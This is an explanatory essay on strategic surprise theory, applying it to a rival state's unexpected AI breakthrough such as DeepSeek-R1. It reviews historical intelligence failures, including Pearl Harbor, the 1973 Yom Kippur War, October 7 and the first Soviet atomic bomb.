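# Strategic surprise theory and the prospect of an unanticipated AI breakthrough by a rival state

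## What is strategic surprise, and when would an AI advance count as one?

Strategic surprise is an act or new capability of a rival that overturns a government's planning assumptions and catches it unprepared. The best-known cases are the attacks by Japan on Pearl Harbor in 1941, by Egypt and Syria on Israel in 1973, and by al-Qaeda on the United States in 2001. Scholars and former intelligence officers have studied such cases closely since the early 1960s. Their work, known as strategic surprise theory, centers on the finding that the victim often had evidence of what was coming. The literature also covers technology, chiefly the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1949 and the satellite Sputnik in 1957. It has covered artificial intelligence (AI) since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model named R1.

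The Israeli scholar Efraim Kam divided surprise into three parts, as summarized in *Early Warning Revisited* (Shapira, 2025): events depart from what the victim expected, the victim has not prepared for that time and place, and the victim cannot respond effectively once the event arrives. A government can foresee an attack in general terms and still have its aircraft parked in the open. Not every surprise is strategic. In a 2017 memo for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, William Inboden gives the example of Gambia, where Adama Barrow's election victory over President Yahya Jammeh surprised outside observers but did not upset any working assumption of American strategy.

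### What a rival will do, and what it can do

A government can misjudge whether, when, where and how a rival will act, or it can misjudge what the rival is able to do. The Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 were a surprise about a rival's actions. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) point out in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* that the weapon was already known, and the surprise was that Moscow dared to put it there. Japan's leaders in 1945 misjudged a rival's capability. According to Bar (2025), in *Intelligence and the “Unknown Unknown”*, they knew of the technology behind the atomic bomb but thought it infeasible, and did not expect the Americans to build one.

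Shapira reports that the American political scientist Richard Betts applied a similar distinction to the daily work of intelligence agencies. For factual or technical questions, the hard part is collecting the information, but for questions that depend on a rival's political choice, it is analysis, because the rival may not have decided yet.

An AI breakthrough is first a matter of capability. Chips, electricity and staff take months or years to assemble and leave traces, whereas conduct can change within a day, as when a leader decides on war and then calls it off. But the traces show effort, which is an uncertain guide to results. An outsider who finds a large computing center still does not know how good its model will be. Whether the rival then publishes a strong model, sells it or keeps it for the military is a question of conduct.

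### Signals, noise, preconceptions and warning

Four terms recur throughout the theory. A signal is evidence that points to the event that is actually coming. Noise is irrelevant, ambiguous or misleading evidence that competes with signals. A preconception is a settled belief about a rival that shapes how officials interpret new evidence. A warning is a judgment, delivered to someone who can act on it, that a dangerous event may be coming.

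Suppose a driver's engine begins to knock. The knock is a signal, while the radio, the rough road and a loose bottle in the trunk are noise. The driver had the car serviced last week and is sure nothing is wrong with it. Because of this preconception, the driver mistakes the knock for the bottle. A passenger who recognizes the sound has only a suspicion, which becomes a warning when the passenger tells the driver to pull over.

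Roberta Wohlstetter, an American strategist, brought the language of signals and noise into the field with her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor. Zarate and Sokolski (2009), in *Nuclear Heuristics*, a collection of writings by Wohlstetter and her husband Albert, quote her conclusion that the relevant material was available but a mass of irrelevant material hid it. She also cautioned that evidence that looks unmistakable in hindsight was ambiguous at the time, and that officials could find good support for the wrong readings too. Nobody can sort signals from noise with full confidence until the event has happened, so anyone judging a past surprise has to allow for that.

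Cynthia Grabo, who spent most of her career as a US intelligence analyst working on warning, holds in *Anticipating Surprise* (2002) that a warning does not exist until the policymaker has received it and knows that it is one. She recalls a meeting at which someone noted that analysts using her method had correctly forecast both North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 and China's entry into that war. A newcomer replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, because no one believed them.

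### When the picture itself is wrong

In a 1983 book on the Yom Kippur War, the Israeli strategist Zvi Lanir distinguished situational surprises, which leave the victim's picture of the world intact, from fundamental surprises, which show that picture to be wrong. He illustrated the difference with a story about the lexicographer Noah Webster, which Cline (2026) retells in *This Is an Every-Service Problem*. Webster came home early and found his wife with another man. She told him that he had surprised her, and he replied that she had astonished him. Her surprise was situational, since she had only misjudged when he would return and an hour's notice would have let her avoid being caught. Webster's was fundamental because he had been wrong about his marriage, and notice would only have led him to discover that sooner.

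*Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) lists Lanir's four marks of a fundamental surprise. Such a surprise refutes basic beliefs about how things work, and nobody can specify beforehand what to watch for. Advance information causes the surprise instead of averting it. Learning from it is hard, whereas learning from a situational surprise seems easy.

Wears and Webb study a 67-hour computer failure at a large teaching hospital. A network component broke, which everyone knew could happen. The system then would not restart because, years earlier, an abandoned project had left modules behind and changed the permissions on the start-up files. The technical staff knew about neither. The broken part was a situational surprise, but it exposed a fundamental one, that the department did not understand its own system. The hospital's review produced 104 lessons, most of them local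 and technical, but few people outside the IT staff learned the deeper lesson. Wears and Webb see a strong general tendency to reinterpret fundamental surprises as situational ones. A government may be doing the same if it explains away a rival's AI advance as one firm's clever trick.

The labels are harder to apply than to define. Lanir counted 1973 as fundamental because the war exposed flaws in Israel's image of its own strength. Bar, a former senior Israeli intelligence officer, counts the same war as situational, arguing that Egypt and Syria were the main targets of Israeli intelligence, which had merely convinced itself not to expect an attack. Bar calls a surprise fundamental when nobody had considered the scenario possible, whereas Lanir uses the term when the event discredits what the victim believed, including beliefs about itself.

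Bar's yardstick also conflates a failure of imagination, in which officials never consider a possibility, with a misjudgment of its likelihood. By Bar's account, Japan's leaders made the second error, because they had considered the atomic bomb and dismissed it. Lanir's test is more useful for AI. Someone has publicly predicted almost every advance one could name, so very little is strictly unimaginable, but beliefs about who can achieve an advance, and with what resources, can still be badly wrong.

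### A framework for technology

In a paper for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, Langan Riekhof and Lin propose a provisional framework. They define strategic technological surprise as a technology-related development that significantly and unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response.

The definition rests on four criteria drawn from historical cases. The first is the perpetrator. A capability that alters power can be a strategic concern when a rival state acquires it, even if the United States had it first. The second is the surprised party, who must be a decision maker responsible for policy on the matter. Surprise among the public or investors is not enough. Decision makers can be surprised despite a warning because it came too early, seemed improbable or did not suit their agenda. Third,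 the disruption must be deep and widespread within at least one domain. Fourth, the event must warrant a major response, such as a shift of resources, new institutions or a change of policy.

They then sort technological surprises by the stage at which a technology catches decision makers out.

| Stage | What decision makers fail to expect | Example in Langan Riekhof and Lin |
| --- | --- | --- |
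| Emergence | A discovery that overturns accepted science | Cold fusion, had it worked |
| Timing | The date at which a technology arrives | The first Soviet atomic bomb |
| Application | A new use for an existing technology | Hobby drones that drop grenades in Ukraine |
| Diffusion and adoption | The speed or scale of its spread | Smartphones serving as bank and identity card in developing countries |
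| Secondary effects | Harm or upheaval that surfaces much later | Asbestos; the printing press |
| Compounding effects | The result of several technologies combining | The internet together with cheap computers and phones |

Langan Riekhof and Lin think the emergence of a technology is now less likely to surprise anyone, because so much research is public. They see more risk in unplanned applications and long-run effects. But a rival's AI breakthrough fits the timing category better than their emphasis suggests. Governments and companies already expect more capable models, and a rival could surprise them by building one sooner than expected. The surprise could also come from diffusion, since a cheap, good-enough Chinese model that half the world adopts could matter more than a brilliant one that stays in a laboratory.

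The lower rows of the table apply the idea very broadly. Asbestos had no perpetrator, and the two authors accept that with some technologies the actors matter less than the impact. That is reasonable for a general theory of disruption, but an account of surprise by a rival state has to include the perpetrator.

### The trouble with counting the response

Langan Riekhof and Lin acknowledge a difficulty with the response criterion. If a surprise is strategic partly because policymakers react to it, then calling it strategic becomes, in their words, "a somewhat discretionary decision".

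As a test for particular cases, this is close to circular. A modest advance would count as strategic if a government panicked over it, while a serious one would not count if the government failed to react. The framework offers a partial way out by requiring that the event *warrant* a major response, which depends on the event and not on the mood in Washington. But judging whether a response is warranted takes a measure of importance that is independent of the reaction. The disruption criterion hints at such a measure but does not supply one.

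Early reactions are a poor guide to whether an event is a strategic surprise. Inboden observes that a government's first response is often inadequate because officials have not grasped how much has changed. Protests in Tunisia in December 2010 surprised Washington, but in his view they became strategic only in late January 2011, when the uprising reached Egypt and threatened Hosni Mubarak, on whom American policy in the Middle East had relied for three decades. Early reactions can also exaggerate an event's importance. The Atlantic Council memo lists many indicators, including a noticeable effect on American public opinion, and Inboden holds that any one of them may show that a strategic surprise is under way. By that standard, a week of alarmed headlines could make almost any AI release count as a strategic surprise.

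### Some AI vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer trains it on vast amounts of data, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, and it requires large numbers of specialized chips. The United States uses export controls to limit sales of the most advanced chips, and the tools for making them, to China, expecting that less compute will mean weaker models.

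AI capability can spread through open-weight models and distillation. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so outsiders can test it themselves, and third countries gain the capability along with the rival. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a developer that is behind catch up without repeating all of the original work. Distillation and more efficient training methods both weaken the link between compute and capability, and an analyst who judges a rival only by counting its chips will miss them.

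### Four questions for any AI event

The reaction to an advance cannot show whether it was a strategic surprise, so that judgment requires other evidence. Most of this evidence concerns four questions: who was surprised, what evidence existed beforehand, which assumption failed, and whether the balance of advantage changed.

Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, in *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy*, argue that reviews of foreign policy surprises should look closely at who was surprised, in what way and when. An AI advance can easily surprise some groups and not others, because officials, intelligence analysts, researchers and investors follow different sources and hold different expectations. According to the Hoover account, DeepSeek-R1 shocked American policymakers but not most AI researchers. When specialists expected an advance and officials did not, the failure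 was in communicating existing knowledge, not in a lack of intelligence.

Wohlstetter's caution applies to the search for prior evidence. Published papers, earlier models, chip purchases and secret reporting all count, but only as they looked at the time, among the irrelevant and misleading signals around them. A technical paper that anticipated the advance is weak evidence of negligence if hundreds of similar papers led nowhere.

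The failed assumption must be one that plans depended on, and it must be specific enough to be false. "China cannot train a competitive model without the newest chips" is specific enough, but "China is behind" is compatible with almost any event. Stating the assumption also shows which of Lanir's kinds of surprise occurred. Officials suffered a situational surprise if they were wrong about the date, and a fundamental one if they were wrong about what progress in AI requires. In the second case, a better estimate of the date would not have helped them.

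That leaves the balance of advantage, meaning what each side can do relative to the other, at what cost and for how long. An AI release can shake markets and prompt new laws without changing that balance. It would still be a surprise with political consequences, but the only argument for calling it strategic would be the reaction to it. The balance may also shift before the surprise. In Inboden's reading, Sputnik mattered partly because it revealed what the United States could not yet do, which had been true before the launch. Likewise, a government may learn only when a model is released that the balance shifted months earlier, in a laboratory it was not watching.

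## Why did warning fail before Pearl Harbor and the 1973 Yom Kippur War?

The United States in 1941 and Israel in 1973 both had good intelligence about their attackers, so warning failed after the evidence was collected. The American evidence was scattered among offices that never put it together. In Israel, a single office saw most of the evidence but was confident in a wrong explanation for it.

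### What Washington could read in 1941

On December 7, 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed about 2,400 Americans. Much of the writing on the attack is about who was to blame. American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor Who Blundered*, for example, begins with General George Marshall and Admiral Harold Stark, who headed the Army and the Navy in Washington, Lieutenant General Walter Short, who commanded the Army's forces in Hawaii, and Rear Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet. Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) instead reconstructs the intelligence picture as the participants saw it before the attack.

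American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages since 1940, under the cover name Magic. Japan sent the most important ones in a code the Americans called Purple. According to a naval inquiry's account, *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, a unit in the Philippines read such messages for local use. The unit at Pearl Harbor had no machine for Purple and worked on other codes, so Kimmel depended on what Washington chose to forward.

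About a dozen people in Washington saw the decrypts, among them President Franklin Roosevelt, Marshall and Stark. A courier brought the messages in a locked pouch, waited while each official read them, and took them away. The precaution made sense because Japan would have changed its codes at the first hint of a leak, but it kept the officials from comparing one week's messages with the next. Wohlstetter, quoted in the CIA's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*, found that they had no time for a critical review and that each assumed the others interpreted the messages the same way.

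The decrypted Japanese messages showed diplomacy breaking down. Tokyo gave its negotiators a deadline in late November and told them that events would then run automatically. It did not tell them about the attack, so no decrypt mentioned it. American officials correctly concluded that war was close. Japanese troop convoys were moving south, and the officials accurately listed British and Dutch targets in Southeast Asia, but none of their last-minute lists included Pearl Harbor.

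The final decrypt, which came on the morning of the attack, showed Tokyo instructing its ambassador to deliver its last reply at 1 p.m. Washington time, early morning in Hawaii. Marshall saw that the hour might matter and wrote a warning to the Pacific commands. The Army's radio link to Honolulu was down, so the message went by commercial telegraph and reached Short hours after the bombing. Cynthia Grabo holds that a warning exists only once the recipient has it, and by that standard Hawaii had no warning that morning.

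### The request for ship positions

In late September 1941, Japan's foreign ministry sent instructions to Nagao Kita, its consul-general in Honolulu. The message divided the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and asked for reports on the vessels in each. The U.S. Army translated it in Washington on October 9, and Army and Navy intelligence officers read it.

The message now looks like a target map, and historians call it the "bomb plot" message. Its first readers thought the grid might be a way to shorten the consul's reports, an aid to saboteurs, or simply a sign of Japanese thoroughness. Tokyo was also asking about ship movements at Manila, Panama and Seattle, though without a grid, and tracking a rival's fleet is ordinary espionage.

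Nobody sent the message to Hawaii, even though Washington had promised Kimmel, at his request, to inform him at once of all important developments. The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) concluded that such information might have given the two commanders a greater sense of urgency and led them to suspect that Hawaii was a target. The report was right to be tentative, because Kimmel would have faced the same competing explanations as the officers in Washington. But he commanded the ships, so he had far more reason to worry about the worst explanation.

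### The war warning and the last hour

On November 27 the Navy sent Kimmel a message that it called a war warning. Stark's staff expected an aggressive Japanese move within days and listed the likely targets: the Philippines, Thailand, the Malay Peninsula and perhaps Borneo. The Army told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment, but that he should not alarm civilians.

Short thought the danger was sabotage by local residents of Japanese descent, so he had his aircraft parked close together, where a few guards could watch them. This also made them easy to bomb. He reported to Washington that he had gone on alert against sabotage, and nobody there corrected him. According to the Department of Defense review, each side misunderstood the other. The commanders in Hawaii counted on Washington for timely notice of an attack, while Washington assumed that the warning had made them more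 vigilant and did not look closely at what they were doing.

Earlier alerts had also made new warnings less effective. Wohlstetter examines three of them, the latest on October 16. No attack had followed any of the three, so an officer who received a fourth alert in November had some reason to treat it as another false alarm.

Two further signals came on the morning of December 7. At about 6:45 the destroyer *Ward* sank a small submarine near the harbor entrance. The captain's report passed slowly by telephone from one naval office to another. The Navy had received false submarine reports before, and when Kimmel heard of this one he waited for confirmation.

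Shortly after 7:00, two privates at the Army's Opana radar station saw a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles to the north. They telephoned the information center, where the lieutenant on duty was new to the work. He knew that American bombers were due from California and told the privates not to worry. The first bombs fell shortly before 8:00. The congressional inquiry's *Index of Exhibits* lists the station's plot of the early flights, which recorded the raid's approach before the attack began.

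The Navy knew about the submarine and the Army knew about the radar contact, but neither told the other in time. Each report had a reasonable explanation on its own, but together they would have been harder to dismiss. Even a correct reading would have given less than an hour's warning, enough to man the guns and get some aircraft into the air, but not to move the fleet to safety.

### Hindsight and the "poverty of expectations"

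Wohlstetter opens her last chapter by remarking that the United States had never had so complete an intelligence picture of an enemy. But she adds that no person or agency held all the signals at any one time, and that the signals competed for attention with a mass of material about the war in Europe and a possible Japanese attack on Siberia. Her main conclusion is that signals stand out only in hindsight, and the reaction of congressional investigators in 1946 supports it. They thought the decrypts unmistakably showed the threat to Pearl Harbor, although the Army and Navy planners who had the decrypts in 1941 had all overlooked it.

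In his foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling saw less danger in misread signals than in "a poverty of expectations", a routine obsession with dangers that are familiar but not necessarily likely. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) reproduces a longer extract in which he traces this obsession to the way governments work. They need a few vivid, simple dangers to focus on in budget hearings, talks with allies and public debate. Planners ought to consider a much wider range, but the influential ones are busy and also have to attend the hearings and talks.

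If warnings are missed because of noise, better sorting should help, but if they are missed because of mistaken expectations, the people sorting will look for the wrong thing. The evidence from 1941 gives some support to both explanations. In March 1941 the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii wrote that the most likely and most dangerous form of attack on Oahu was a surprise raid by carrier aircraft, possibly at dawn. The failure was therefore not strictly one of imagination, but the possibility of a raid had little effect on the daily expectations of the people reading the decrypts or watching the radar.

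L. B. Kirkpatrick, the senior CIA official who reviewed Wohlstetter's history for the agency, admired it but thought her too pessimistic. She had written that governments must accept uncertainty and make plans that work despite it. Kirkpatrick replied that the United States had no means of systematic analysis or unified estimates in 1941, and that postwar reforms had removed many of those weaknesses. But a unified estimate can be wrong, as Israel's was in 1973.

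### The Israeli "Concept"

Israel had captured the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967, and both countries had vowed to take them back. They attacked together on October 6, 1973, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israeli military intelligence had relied on a theory that Israelis came to call the Concept. According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, the theory was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyze the Israeli air force on its main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. If this was right, neither country would go to war while Egypt lacked the aircraft.

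The Concept began as good intelligence. The Israeli journalist Amir Oren, in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (2023), traces it to Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Gamal Abdel Nasser and a secret source for Israel, who supplied the reasoning from Egyptian documents and discussions. According to that reasoning, President Anwar Sadat wanted a weapon that could threaten Israel's cities, to deter Israel from bombing Egypt's cities and keep the fighting in Sinai. The analysts had only to watch for that weapon, and they did not expect the Soviet Union to deliver enough strike aircraft before 1974 or 1975.

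Soviet Scud missiles, which could reach Israeli cities, came to Egypt in the early summer of 1973. Israeli analysts debated whether they had arrived and who controlled them, and concluded that Egypt's army could not yet use them. Sadat had also abandoned the strategy that the Concept had correctly described, and no longer planned to wait for the aircraft. In October 1972 he told his generals to prepare for a limited war with the weapons they had. They would cross the Suez Canal under the cover of antiaircraft missiles and go only a short way into Sinai, which did not require control of the sky over Israel.

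In the spring of 1973, Marwan and other sources reported that Egypt would attack in May. Major General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought it unlikely. The army's chief of staff, Lieutenant General David Elazar, took the reports more seriously, raised readiness and sped up the formation of new units, at a cost of tens of millions of Israeli pounds. When no attack came, Zeira's standing rose, and anyone who wanted to mobilize in the fall had to argue against the man who had been right in the spring. The spring reports may not have been wrong, however, since a leader can plan an attack in earnest and then postpone it. Wohlstetter had written that analysts hesitate to make bold predictions partly because such moves can be reversed.

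### An exercise that explained everything

At the start of October, Egypt massed its forces along the Suez Canal under cover of a large exercise. Syria's army was also at the front, but analysts could read its deployment as defensive because Israeli aircraft had shot down about a dozen Syrian jets on September 13. The Agranat Commission found that the size of the forces and their orientation toward the front lines were unprecedented. Israeli military intelligence nevertheless classed the Egyptian deployment with the exercises of earlier years.

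The cover worked because preparations for an exercise look much like preparations for a war. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of war at one in twenty. If an attack and an exercise would both bring troops and bridging equipment to the canal, reports of troops and equipment there should not change that estimate, however many arrive. Analysts therefore needed to look for signs that an exercise would seldom produce. A sign ten times as likely before a war as before an exercise would raise the chance to about one in three, enough to justify calling up reserves.

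According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, on October 1 and 3, 1973, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov of the intelligence staff of Israel's Southern Command gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedalia, papers pointing to Egyptian preparations for war. Gedalia did not pass the analysis on.

In late September, King Hussein of Jordan also warned Prime Minister Golda Meir at a secret meeting near Tel Aviv. A well-placed source in the Syrian army had told the Jordanians that Syrian forces were in position to attack. Israeli military intelligence saw little new in this, and Hussein could not give a date. Oren notes that the Egyptian and Syrian general staffs did not confirm October 6 as the date of the attack until October 3, so the king could not have known it.

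On October 4 and 5 the Soviet Union flew the families of its advisers out of Egypt and Syria, which an exercise does not usually require. The commission found that military intelligence began to lose confidence on the morning of Friday, October 5, but the intelligence summary that day still rated the probability of war as low, and even "lower than low".

Late that night Marwan met the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, in London and told him that war would begin the next day. At about 4:30 a.m. on Saturday, Zeira notified the army that the attack would come at 6 p.m. on both fronts, but it came at about 2 p.m. At the canal, a single Israeli division faced five Egyptian ones. Israel's defense depended on reservists, who had to collect their equipment and travel some 250 kilometers to get there. The commission concluded that the warning was too short for an orderly call-up,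 and that the four-hour error also left the regular troops out of position.

### Whom the Agranat Commission blamed

The commission heard 58 witnesses in 140 sessions over about four months, according to JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report*. It gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. First, the analysts clung to the Concept after it had become obsolete. Second, Zeira had promised the army that he could always give enough warning of an all-out attack for an orderly mobilization, and the commission found no grounds for that promise. Third, the analysts misread numerous warning reports because of the Concept.

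The promise may have done as much damage as the Concept, because the army built its defense plans partly on it. The commission found that nobody had made a detailed plan for a simultaneous surprise attack on both fronts with only the regular forces available. It also faulted Elazar for not recommending a partial mobilization at the beginning of the week, when he could see that the enemy forces were ready to attack, even if their intentions were unclear.

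The Agranat Commission called for the removal of Elazar and four intelligence officers, including Zeira, Gedalia and Brigadier General Arye Shalev, Zeira's deputy for research. It cleared Defense Minister Moshe Dayan of direct personal responsibility, reasoning that he had followed his generals' advice, and praised Meir for ordering full mobilization on the Saturday morning. Many Israelis did not accept this division of blame, and Meir resigned soon after the report appeared.

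Oren thinks the commission misidentified the fatal assumption. He says Israel's leaders stopped relying on the estimate that war was unlikely about 36 hours before the war began. They suspected an attack was coming, asked Washington to calm the other side and ordered a full alert of the regular forces, though that alert did not happen. But they did not call up the reserves, because they believed the regular army could stop an invasion alone. He argues that this belief in Israel's own strength, which the politicians shared, was the disastrous one, and that it also made Meir less willing to offer Egypt the withdrawal that might have prevented the war.

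The commission's own evidence supports part of this, since a government that doubted its regular forces would have wanted a plan for fighting without reserves. But Oren's account does not excuse the analysts, because calling up the reserves was expensive and politically awkward, and their estimate of "low probability" on the Friday gave ministers a respectable reason to wait.

### The analysts or the system?

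The Israeli political scientist Uri Bar-Joseph puts more weight on individuals' conduct. He and the psychologist Arie Kruglanski argued that Zeira and his chief analyst for Egypt, Lieutenant Colonel Yona Bandman, had an unusually strong need for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity, which led them to disregard evidence that reopened the question. The commission had similarly described Zeira as highly able, very sure of himself and ready to act as the final arbiter on intelligence.

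Bar-Joseph also accuses Zeira of misleading his superiors about a secret source. Israel had what officials called the "special means of collection", by most accounts devices that tapped Egyptian communications. As The Wilson Quarterly (2014) summarizes Bar-Joseph's argument, the country's leaders were misled by their faith in this technology. They expected it to pick up any preparations for war and were reassured when it produced nothing, but Zeira had not put it into full operation. The silence would have been evidence of peace only if the taps were active, and Elazar and Dayan could not tell whether they were.

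Historians still argue over Zeira's intentions. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz asks whether Zeira deliberately deceived Elazar and Dayan when he led them to believe that the devices were working, and how likely it was that the devices would have given warning in time. The article's title plays on the biblical story of Jacob deceiving his father and suggests that Dayan was behind Zeira's decision.

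Other accounts blame the system. According to *From Groupthink to Polythink in the Yom Kippur Decisions of 1973*, most earlier studies explained the Concept by groupthink, the tendency of members of a close group to converge on one view through social pressure, deference to a leader and self-censorship. The Agranat Commission pointed to a structural fault, which was that military intelligence was the only body in Israel that evaluated intelligence. The chief of staff, the defense minister and the cabinet therefore all received the same estimate and had nothing to check it against. American intelligence also thought war unlikely, largely because it relied on the Israeli assessment.

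These explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Zeira's personality helps to explain why the Concept survived the first week of October, but not where it came from, since he had held his post for only a year and had inherited the Concept from his predecessors. His conduct mattered so much because no rival office could overrule him or ask to see what the special means had collected. A different chief might have prevented the surprise in 1973, but Israel would still have depended on one person's judgment in the next crisis.

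### Opposite faults, opposite remedies

Scattered evidence was the main problem in 1941 and a firm preconception in 1973, but each case involved both. American planners also had a preconception that Japan would strike south and leave Hawaii alone. Some of Israel's evidence, including Siman-Tov's papers, did not reach the people who needed it. Records in the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* show that Tourism Minister Moshe Kol complained afterward that he had learned of a possible attack only at noon on the day the war began, though there had been information ten days earlier.

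Still, the main fault differed, and so did the reforms. The Americans concluded that someone should see all the evidence. President Harry Truman created the Central Intelligence Group, the CIA's predecessor, in January 1946 to bring the departments' intelligence together. That August, the group produced a memorandum on the congressional findings, *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946). Israel, which had concentrated its analysis, concluded that it needed more than one opinion, so it gave the Mossad and the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, their own analysts and direct access to political leaders.

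A reform that addresses one of these failures can make the other more likely. Pooling all the evidence in one office makes it easier to connect the pieces, but also makes it easier for everyone to interpret them using the same mistaken theory. Competing offices are less likely to all hold the same theory, but they may not show each other their evidence.

### September 11 and October 7

The 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the al-Qaeda attacks of September 11, 2001, named a failure of imagination as the most important failure in its 2004 report. The commission recorded that some officials had thought about terrorists using aircraft as weapons, so the failure was not strictly one of imagination. Its complaint was that no agency routinely worked through such ideas, so they never led to preparations, just as the 1941 forecast of a dawn raid on Oahu had not. The commission also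 found the scattering of information that Wohlstetter had described. The CIA knew that two of the future hijackers had links to al-Qaeda but was slow to tell the FBI that they had entered the United States. Analysts later used Wohlstetter's book to study the 2001 attacks, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019).

The Hamas attack on Israel of October 7, 2023, killed more than 1,200 people and came fifty years and a day after the Yom Kippur War began. It resembled the 1973 attack more closely than it resembled Pearl Harbor. Israeli intelligence officers had studied the 1973 failure for decades. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* reports that Moshe Ya'alon read the full Agranat report in 1995, when he learned he would head military intelligence. Aviv Kochavi, who later held the same post and then commanded the army until January 2023, published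 an article warning against organizations that feel satisfied and lack constant doubt.

Institutions built on the lessons of past surprises were still vulnerable to new ones. In *7 October*, Bar (2024) argues that the pluralism introduced after 1973 had gradually given way to consensus again. Even the unit whose job was to challenge the prevailing view had lost staff, rank and relevance.

After investigating its own conduct, the army concluded in February 2025 that it had failed to protect Israeli civilians. Its intelligence officers had believed that Hamas was deterred and preferred calm, and they had considered a large ground invasion from Gaza unrealistic. They had obtained a Hamas plan for such an invasion, code-named Jericho Wall, but treated it as an aspiration. The night before the attack, they noticed unusual activity, including the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, and found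 harmless explanations for it. The Shin Bet, which also investigated itself, reported in March 2025 that it too had failed to turn the plan into a usable warning, and criticized a government policy of buying quiet that had let Hamas build up its forces. In November 2025, a panel of retired officers under Major General Sami Turgeman judged many of the army's investigations inadequate.

These findings point to the same cause as in 1973, a belief about the enemy that outlasted the evidence for it. But they come largely from institutions examining themselves, and they leave open how far ministers shared or encouraged the belief. In October 2026 Israel still had no independent account (*As Israel delays a state inquiry into October 7*, The Jerusalem Post). *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* (Yonatan, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a dispute over who should appoint the members of an inquiry.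 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who was in office during the attack, opposed a state commission and wanted politicians to choose the inquiry's members. Critics of the delay warned that evidence would disappear and memories would blur (Helm, 2026, *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*).

The Agranat Commission delivered its interim report within six months of the 1973 war. On November 25, 2026, more than three years after the Hamas attack, Israel's newly elected parliament gave preliminary approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a bill for a state commission to investigate the attack. According to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026), the bill still has to pass three more readings. The commission would have five members and a year to publish an interim report.

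## Were Sputnik and the first Soviet atomic bomb really surprises?

The first Soviet atomic bomb test, on August 29, 1949, surprised the US government, which had expected it several years later. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, did not surprise the government. The Soviet Union launched it on October 4, 1957, within the period American intelligence had forecast, and President Dwight Eisenhower knew the forecasts. But the launch shocked the public and most of Congress, and Eisenhower had not prepared for their reaction.

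### How far off was the forecast?

On July 6, 1948, CIA director Rear Admiral Roscoe Hillenkoetter sent President Truman a memorandum on the Soviet atomic project. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gives mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. The intelligence staffs of the State Department, the Army, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission agreed.

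The test came about ten months before the memorandum's first date, mid-1950, and almost four years before its second, in 1953. Accounts of the error differ because they count from different dates. Hillenkoetter, counting from mid-1950, told a congressional committee in October 1949 that the error was only a few months and that he did not think the country had been taken by surprise (Burr, 2009). Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, counts almost four years from 1953, but calls that year the "earliest probable date", which merges the memorandum's two dates into one. Burr (2019), in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test*, gives one to four years. American Heritage's *1949 Fifty Years Ago* (1999) says experts predicted about 1952, a date that is not in the memorandum.

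Four years is the fairer figure because planners prepare for the date they are told is likely, and they had little reason to hurry for one described as "remotely possible".

The forecast also got worse as analysts worked on it. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces it from October 1946, when analysts expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By December 1947 they doubted that the Soviets could produce one before 1953. A report of August 24, 1949, five days before the test, still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. According to Burr, another report gave the same date on September 20, three weeks after the test.

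### Uranium, factories and spies

Very little information was coming out of the Soviet Union, so the analysts reasoned from how much uranium they thought the Soviets had and how long the Americans had taken to build a bomb. Prewar surveys showed no rich uranium ore on Soviet territory, and the United States and Britain had bought up most of the known supply elsewhere. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment that a uranium plant would need. Steury thinks faith in this blockade probably explains why the forecast slipped toward 1953.

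The best evidence against the uranium theory came from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. In January 1947 a source there reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. Very pure calcium is used to extract uranium metal from ore, and American factories made only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. The analysts calculated that the shipments could produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. In June they reported that this pointed to two large reactors for making plutonium, the explosive material in one type of bomb, but they set the finding aside because the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a project of that size.

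The ore figure rested on old surveys of a country that Western geologists could no longer visit, while the calcium figure came from a well-placed source and agreed with wartime aerial photographs. The analysts still trusted the ore figure over the calcium figure, much as Israeli analysts in 1973 trusted the Concept over reports of troops at the canal. The same June 1947 report also included a worst case, in which the Soviets matched the American pace from then on. It put the first Soviet bomb in January 1950, which was closer to the actual date than any later estimate in Steury's account.

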